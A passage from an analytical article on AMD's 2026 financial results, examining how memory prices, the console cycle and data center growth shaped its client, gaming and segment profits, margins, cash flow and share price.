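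Client revenue also hints at weak desktop sales. It rose 23%, but a 34% increase in shipments and a 6% fall in average price should have raised processor revenue by about 26%. The rest of the Client business, which includes chipsets for desktop motherboards, must have grown more slowly or shrunk.

Many desktop processors go to gamers who build or upgrade their own PCs. They pay for memory separately, often when they buy the processor, so they see its full price. High memory prices may therefore have hurt AMD's desktop processor sales to gamers, which it does not count as Gaming revenue, while growth in notebook sales hid the effect.

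Businesses were less sensitive to higher prices. Sales of Ryzen Pro, AMD's processors for company PCs, rose by more than 50%. If the price of a notebook goes up by $100, a company that keeps it for four years pays $25 more a year, which is trivial compared with an employee's salary. Microsoft had also ended free support for Windows 10 in October 2025, giving companies with old computers a reason to replace them.

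AMD also took sales from Intel. On the August call, according to StatementDog, Su said the PC market had held up better than most people expected. That description doesn't fit a market growing by a third, so much of AMD's 34% growth must have come from a larger market share or from PC makers adding to their inventories. Mercury Research reported a record AMD share of x86 processors, which supports the first explanation, though that figure includes servers.

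Early buying could account for some of the rest. A PC maker that expects memory to cost 60% more next quarter has a reason to build notebooks now, and it needs processors to build them. Companies planning to replace their computers in the autumn have the same reason to order in the spring. AMD did not cite early buying as a cause, and its second-quarter figures do not distinguish early buying from lasting demand.

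### The second half of 2026 and the warning for 2027

Early buying would weaken AMD's later sales, and Client revenue did weaken in the third quarter. In August, AMD forecast that Client revenue would grow slightly from the second quarter, but it fell 4%, to $2,949 million, according to Blackwood. It had grown about 10% between the same two quarters of 2025. Year-over-year growth slowed from 23% in the second quarter to 7% in the third.

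AMD was therefore wrong about both halves of the Client and Gaming segment. Client did worse than forecast, losing $113 million, while gaming did better. Competition explains part of the Client result, since Intel's desktop sales recovered in the third quarter, but Jon Peddie Research found that PC processor shipments also fell across the industry.

In early 2026, Su already expected the PC market to shrink and told analysts that AMD would concentrate on business customers and more expensive PCs, according to TechRadar's *Our focus areas are enterprise and just continuing to grow*. In August she forecast a weaker second half, in line with TrendForce's *3Q26 Memory Price Forecast* (2026), which predicted that brands would raise retail prices, ship fewer devices and order parts more cautiously.

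By November, AMD's outlook for the PC market had become much worse. Su said the company was planning for it to "decline by a double-digit percentage" in 2027. AMD still expects to do better than the market, helped by business sales and new Ryzen processors, which TechSpot expects to use the Zen 6 design.

AMD's client business brings in about $3 billion a quarter. If that revenue fell 10% along with the market, it would drop by about $300 million a quarter, nearly as much as gaming revenue fell between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. To keep its unit sales level in a market that shrinks by 10%, AMD would have to increase its share by a ninth, for example from 27% to 30%. It made much larger gains in early 2026, but Intel's recovery may make such gains harder to repeat.

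### The case that AI is shrinking AMD's gaming business

TechSpot's *AMD's data center business just more than doubled* (August 2026) claimed in its headline that "gaming is paying the price". Memory prices are the best evidence for this claim, because AMD itself blamed component costs for weaker demand for graphics cards.

Memory costs probably also played a part in the higher console prices, and so in some of the fall in semi-custom revenue.

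Factory capacity is another possible link. Taiwan's TSMC makes the RX 9070 XT's graphics chip and the main chiplets of many Turin server processors on closely related 4-nanometer processes. The graphics chip measures about 357 square millimeters and goes into a card that launched at $599. The 64-core EPYC 9555, which AMD listed at $9,826, has eight of these chiplets with a combined area of about 565 square millimeters. That works out to more than $17 per square millimeter for the server processor and less than $2 for the whole graphics card.

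Large customers get discounts on EPYC, and each processor also contains a separate chip for connections. But even at half the list price, AMD would earn several times more from the same area of silicon by making server processors. AMD could not meet demand for EPYC in the first half of 2026, so it had a strong incentive to use scarce wafers for those processors.

There is little evidence that AMD gave Radeon too few wafers. It attributed weak graphics sales to demand, and the French shops had plenty of cards. In the second quarter it also began selling the RX 9070 GRE card in more countries, which would be odd if it were short of graphics chips. Console chips are even less likely to have been short of wafers, because they use older manufacturing processes than EPYC's main chiplets.

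AMD's priorities have changed. Su says the company's PC business is focusing on business customers and expensive models, and AMD told investors that it had hired more researchers and engineers to support its AI strategy. In 2024, before the memory shortage, AMD decided not to compete with Nvidia's most expensive gaming cards. These choices may reduce sales of future generations of its products, but they explain little of a single year's decline, because the Radeon cards on sale in mid-2026 were largely the same ones that had sold well in mid-2025.

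### The case for the console cycle

Before AMD began warning about component costs, it predicted that semi-custom revenue would fall because the consoles were aging. Gaming revenue had also fallen much further in 2024, when memory was cheap. The 2026 decline looks larger partly because it is measured against a strong second quarter of 2025.

Between the first and third quarters of 2026, the price index in the table above rose by 85% and AMD's gaming revenue rose by 7%. If memory prices were the main influence on gaming revenue, it should have fallen.

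This comparison has weaknesses. Holiday orders for console chips can hide a fall in underlying demand, and rising bundle prices can raise Radeon revenue while gamers buy fewer cards. The effect of expensive memory may also be delayed. Still, the fastest rise in memory prices did not cause a steep fall in AMD's gaming revenue within the year.

The claim also conflates the AI boom with AMD's own AI business. Nvidia's AI business is far larger than AMD's, and several other companies make AI chips that use HBM. If AMD had never sold an accelerator, memory would still be scarce and graphics cards expensive, but AMD would have less data center revenue to offset the decline in gaming revenue.

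### How much of the $343 million fall can prices explain?

AMD does not say how much of the fall came from consoles and how much from graphics cards, so the next table shows three possible splits. All three assume that in the second quarter of 2025 Radeon brought in $250 million, the estimate based on Jon Peddie Research's shipment figures, and semi-custom chips brought in the other $872 million. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

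| Graphics share of the fall | Fall in graphics | Fall in consoles | Radeon revenue | Semi-custom revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34 | 309 | −14% | −35% |
| 25% | 86 | 257 | −34% | −29% |
| 40% | 137 | 206 | −55% | −24% |

A Radeon share above 50% would contradict AMD's statement that the decline was primarily due to semi-custom chips, and even the 40% row looks unlikely. In that row, Radeon sales fell by $137 million in the second quarter. Since they were up over the first half of 2026 as a whole, they would have to have gained more than that in the first quarter. Total gaming revenue grew by only $73 million that quarter, so semi-custom revenue would have had to fall by at least $64 million. That is possible, but it would mean that Radeon sales more than halved within a few months of a very large gain.

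The first two rows also fit better with the 36% fall in PS5 sales and the 29% fall in Xbox hardware revenue, though these are only a rough guide to chip orders.

The splits allow a rough estimate of the effect of prices. A low estimate attributes all of the fall in graphics to prices and none of the fall in consoles. A high estimate adds a third of the console decline, roughly the share that the consoles' age did not explain in the earlier comparison with the PS4.

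| Graphics share of the fall | Low estimate | High estimate | Gaming decline without the high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34 | 137 | −18% |
| 25% | 86 | 172 | −15% |
| 40% | 137 | 206 | −12% |

On these assumptions, prices account for 10% to 60% of the fall. The middle row's range of a quarter to a half seems the most reasonable, but even its low estimate may be too high. Radeon was selling unusually well in the second quarter of 2025 because its new cards had just come out, so some of the later decline would have happened regardless of memory prices.

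In every row, gaming revenue would still have fallen by at least 12% without the price effect. AI demand probably made an existing decline considerably worse. That demand may matter more in 2027, when AMD expects the PC market to shrink and Microsoft must decide how much memory it can afford to put in the next Xbox.

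## What the shift did to profit, cash and the share price

Data Center earned 68% of the combined profit of AMD's three segments in the second quarter of 2026. A year earlier, Client and Gaming earned the most, and would have even without the MI308 export charge.

### Profit by segment

The table shows operating income in millions of dollars, with its share of revenue in brackets. AMD published the second-quarter figures in August. Blackwood and 凤凰网 give the segment profits for the third quarter, and the All Other figure for that quarter is the remainder.

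| Segment | Q2 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center | −155 (−5%) | 2,103 (31%) | 2,882 (34%) |
| Client and Gaming | 767 (21%) | 582 (15%) | 573 (15%) |
| Embedded | 275 (33%) | 386 (40%) | 453 (41%) |
| All Other | −1,021 | −1,081 | −1,076 |
| Total | −134 (−2%) | 1,990 (17%) | 2,832 (21%) |

Data Center's profit improved by $2,258 million from a year earlier, but $800 million of that came from the absence of the export charge. Without the charge, the segment would have earned about $645 million in the second quarter of 2025, or 20% of its revenue. On that basis, its profit more than tripled while its revenue doubled.

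Profit grew faster than revenue because many of AMD's costs don't depend on how many chips it sells. Designing a processor costs the same whether customers buy one million or two million. The Data Center segment earned about 42 cents of operating profit on each additional dollar of revenue, twice what it earned per dollar a year earlier.

Also adding back the roughly $350 million of gross profit on the lost MI308 sales raises the 2025 figure to about $1 billion. On that basis, Data Center's profit roughly doubled. The adjusted 2025 margin would be about 25%, the same as the segment's actual margin one quarter later.

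### Why Client and Gaming earned less

Client and Gaming revenue rose by $220 million, but the segment's profit fell by $185 million, or 24%, so its costs must have grown by $405 million.

On the August call, Hu attributed the lower profit to spending on sales and marketing and on a wider range of future products, according to StatementDog. AMD's company-wide costs fit this explanation. Marketing, general and administrative costs rose 41% to $1,401 million, and research and development costs rose 33% to $2,528 million.

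The fall in gaming sales probably contributed too, although Hu did not mention it. The next table shows the segment's profit and its two revenue lines, in millions of dollars.

| Quarter | Client revenue | Gaming revenue | Segment profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 2,294 | 647 | 496 | 17% |
| Q2 2025 | 2,499 | 1,122 | 767 | 21% |
| Q3 2025 | about 2,750 | about 1,300 | 867 | 21% |
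| Q1 2026 | 2,885 | 720 | 575 | 16% |
| Q2 2026 | 3,062 | 779 | 582 | 15% |
| Q3 2026 | 2,949 | 773 | 573 | 15% |

The segment's profit was 21% of its revenue in the two quarters when gaming revenue was above $1.1 billion, and 15% to 17% in the other four. This is what you would expect if gaming sales help cover fixed costs. By a console's sixth year, AMD has long finished designing the chip, so an extra order mostly adds manufacturing costs.

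But gaming cannot be the whole explanation. Between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, Client revenue rose by $591 million and Gaming revenue by $73 million, yet the segment's profit rose by only $79 million. Either spending grew quickly, as Hu said, or AMD earned less on each PC processor. Lower earnings per processor are plausible because the average selling price fell 6% in the second quarter.

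AMD does not publish the gross margin on its gaming products. The $343 million drop in gaming sales would have reduced profit by about $120 million at a 35% margin, or about $69 million at 20%. Client's growth should have more than made up for either loss, so higher costs must also have held down the segment's profit.

In the third quarter, the segment's profit fell 34% from a year earlier, while its revenue fell only 8%. The profit decline was steeper than the one reported in August, but profit was just $9 million below the second quarter's. As with gaming revenue, the percentage worsened mostly because the comparison was with a stronger quarter in 2025.

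### How the product mix sets gross margin

AMD's gross margin is an average across products with very different margins, so it can change even if the margin on each chip stays the same. Hu told analysts in August that the mix of businesses was the main influence on it. She said server processors raised the average, while margins on data center AI products were slightly below it. She also expected the recovery in Embedded to help the margin in 2027.

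The margins in the example below are invented but consistent with what Hu said. The first set of revenue shares is close to AMD's shares in the second quarter, and the second set is close to what AMD's forecast implies for the fourth quarter, when Helios shipments should be much larger.

| Product group | Assumed gross margin | Share of revenue, Q2 | Share of revenue, Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server processors | 62% | 36% | 35% |
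| AI accelerators and racks | 52% | 22% | 37% |
| PC and gaming chips | 50% | 33% | 22% |
| Embedded | 65% | 9% | 6% |
| Company average | | 56.1% | 55.8% |

The average is the sum of each margin multiplied by its share of revenue. Accelerators grow from 22% to 37% of revenue in this example, but the average barely falls because they mainly replace PC and gaming chips, which have even lower margins.

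New products often start with lower margins because more of the parts are faulty early in production, and AMD has to spread their cost over the parts it can sell. Su said she expected Helios's yield, the share of good parts, to improve over its first few quarters. If the margin on accelerators and racks in the example is 50% at first instead of 52%, the company average drops to 55.1%.

AMD forecasts a non-GAAP gross margin of about 55% for the fourth quarter, down from 56% in the third, 凤凰网 reports. Gross profit would still rise, from about $7.5 billion on revenue of $13.4 billion to about $9.4 billion on revenue of $17 billion. AMD expects operating expenses of about $3.75 billion, which would leave non-GAAP operating income of roughly $5.6 billion, or 33% of revenue, up from 29% in the third quarter.

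Gross margin can rise while gross profit falls. If AMD's gaming products earn a 35% gross margin, the $343 million drop in gaming sales raised the company's second-quarter gross margin by about half a percentage point but reduced its gross profit by $120 million.

The shift toward data centers has raised AMD's gross margin only slightly. Data Center grew from 47% of revenue in the third quarter of 2025 to 64% a year later, according to Kovar, while non-GAAP gross margin rose from the 54% that AMD reported in November 2025 to 56%. Server processors and accelerators were both growing quickly, and their effects on the average margin partly offset each other.

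Excluding the export charge, non-GAAP operating margin rose from 22% in the second quarter of 2025 to 27% in the second quarter of 2026. About half of the increase came from a better gross margin. The rest came from operating expenses growing more slowly than revenue, at 40% compared with 50%.

### Underlying growth in earnings

AMD's non-GAAP earnings per share rose from $0.48 to $1.66, an increase of 246%. Hu told analysts that the comparable increase was about 82%. The export charge explains the difference:

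1. The charge reduced profit before tax by $800 million.
2. At the 13% tax rate AMD uses for its 2026 non-GAAP results, that is $696 million after tax.
3. Divided among 1,630 million shares, it comes to about 43 cents a share.
4. Without the charge, AMD would have earned about $0.91 a share in 2025, and $1.66 is 82% more than that.

GAAP net income rose 163%, from $872 million to $2,297 million, but unusual items in both quarters make the increase harder to interpret. In the 2025 quarter, AMD released $853 million it had set aside for a tax dispute risk, after the Internal Revenue Service approved its request for relief. This gain was slightly larger than the export charge, so AMD reported a net profit despite an operating loss.

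Net income in the second quarter of 2026 included $483 million of gains on long-term investments, which are mostly unrelated to how many chips AMD sold. Before any tax on them, the gains equaled about a fifth of net income. GAAP net income rose 66% from the first quarter, while operating income rose 35%. Excluding investment gains from both quarters, net income rose 38%.

In the third quarter, by contrast, operating income rose 42% from the second quarter, but Blackwood notes that GAAP net income rose only 6%. Investment gains did not raise net income as much as they had in the second quarter, and AMD recorded the $1,097 million cost of its customer warrants. That cost was too large to be part of the difference between AMD's GAAP and non-GAAP operating income, so AMD must have deducted it after operating income. Subtracting it from operating income leaves $1,735 million, about $700 million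 less than the net income AMD reported, so other gains or tax benefits must have made up the difference.

Non-GAAP earnings per share are the best of these measures for comparing the third quarters, because the 2025 figure contains no export charge. They rose 74%, from $1.20 to $2.09, while revenue grew 45%. That increase is close to the adjusted 82% for the second quarter, which suggests that the adjusted figure fairly described AMD's growth and that the reported 246% overstated it.

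### Where the cash went

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus what it spends on buildings and equipment. AMD's fell from $2,566 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $1,558 million in the second, even though revenue and profit rose. *AMD (AMD) Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* describes the first-quarter figure as a record. The second-quarter figure was 32% higher than in the same quarter of 2025.

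The next table shows AMD's cash flows in the first and second quarters, in millions of dollars. The first row is profit after removing items that involve no cash, such as stock-based pay and investment gains. The first-quarter amounts are AMD's six-month totals minus its second-quarter amounts.

| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit adjusted for non-cash items | 2,499 | 3,096 |
| Customers' unpaid bills | +280 | −1,246 |
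| Inventory | −125 | −423 |
| AMD's own unpaid bills | −104 | +2,274 |
| Other short-term items | +405 | −1,335 |
| Cash from operations | 2,955 | 2,366 |
| Capital spending | −389 | −808 |
| Free cash flow | 2,566 | 1,558 |

AMD's business generated about $600 million more cash in the second quarter, before changes in customers' unpaid bills and inventory. Free cash flow fell because those two items tied up more cash and capital spending doubled.

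When AMD delivers a processor, it records the revenue at once, but the customer may pay weeks later. At the end of June, customers owed AMD $7,281 million, or about 57 days of sales, up from 54 days in March. Sales growth alone would have raised the amount owed by about $750 million. The other $500 million probably arose because AMD made more of its sales late in the quarter or gave some customers longer to pay.

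AMD also postponed many of its own payments. Its unpaid bills to suppliers rose by $2,274 million, which added the same amount to cash flow. Without that increase, all else equal, operations would have brought in only about $92 million. Suppliers normally give customers time to pay, so a growing company will owe them more. But AMD has to pay those bills eventually, and if its purchases stop growing, it will no longer get extra cash this way.

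### Why growth in hardware absorbs cash

AMD has to order wafers and other components months before it can sell the finished chips. It held $8,468 million of inventory at the end of June, about five months' worth at the quarter's cost of sales. Hu said AMD had increased its inventory to support data center demand.

Inventory and customers' unpaid bills, minus AMD's own unpaid bills, came to about $10.4 billion, or 90 cents for each dollar of quarterly revenue. If that ratio stayed the same, raising quarterly revenue by $3.6 billion, as AMD forecasts for the fourth quarter, would tie up another $3.3 billion in cash. AMD may need less if it has already bought many of the components, or more if Helios racks take longer to build and install than separate chips.

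AMD gets most of this money back when growth slows and customers pay, unless orders fall so sharply that it has to write off inventory, as it did with the MI308.

Capital spending, a more lasting use of cash, rose to $808 million, from $389 million in the first quarter and $282 million a year earlier. That was 7% of revenue, up from less than 4% in both of those quarters. AMD does not make its own chips, so it needs much less equipment than a manufacturer of its size would. One quarter is too short to establish a new level of spending, since large purchases can fall in the same quarter.

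AMD had $13.1 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, more than twice as much as a year earlier, and $3.2 billion of debt. During the quarter, it put $435 million into long-term investments and bought back no shares under its repurchase program. By November, it had agreed to buy World Labs, an AI research company, and Taalas, which designs specialized chips for running AI models.

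### Why the shares fell in August and rose in November

AMD's shares fell after the August results, although revenue was a record and exceeded the $11.2 billion AMD had forecast in May. Analysts cited the jump in capital spending and investors' high expectations.

Capital spending seems the weaker of these reasons. The increase from the first quarter was about 25 cents a share, which is small next to a share price in the hundreds of dollars. The increase matters more if investors believed AMD would have to keep spending at a higher rate to sell complete AI racks.

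Analysts' questions on the August call showed how high expectations were. Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein noted that AMD had promised faster data center growth in the second half of the year, but its forecast implied that growth would slow from 107% to somewhere in the 80s in the third quarter. Hu replied that AMD was comparing the second half with the first half, when data center revenue had grown 81%. C.J. Muse of Cantor estimated that AMD's forecasts implied about $30 billion of Instinct revenue in 2027, and Su told him the number was probably too low.

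The shares rose after the November results. AMD had again reported record revenue, but its forecast was very different. In August, it had expected revenue growth to slow from 50% in the second quarter to 41% in the third. In November, it expected growth to accelerate from 45% in the third quarter to 66% in the fourth, more than analysts had predicted. Profit was excellent in both reports, so it had little to do with the different reaction.

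AMD's share price could fall a long way if profits disappoint. In late November, a share cost about $454, which was 68 times AMD's non-GAAP earnings per share over the previous four reported quarters ($6.65) and 99 times its GAAP earnings per share ($4.60). In August, Su said AMD expected to significantly exceed its target of $20 in annual earnings per share within the period covered by its long-term plan. The November price was 23 times that target, so investors were paying for profits about three times as large as those AMD had made.

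Gaming has little effect on that calculation. At an assumed 35% gross margin, the lost gaming sales reduced second-quarter earnings by about 6 cents a share after tax, while Data Center's underlying increase in profit added about 76 cents.
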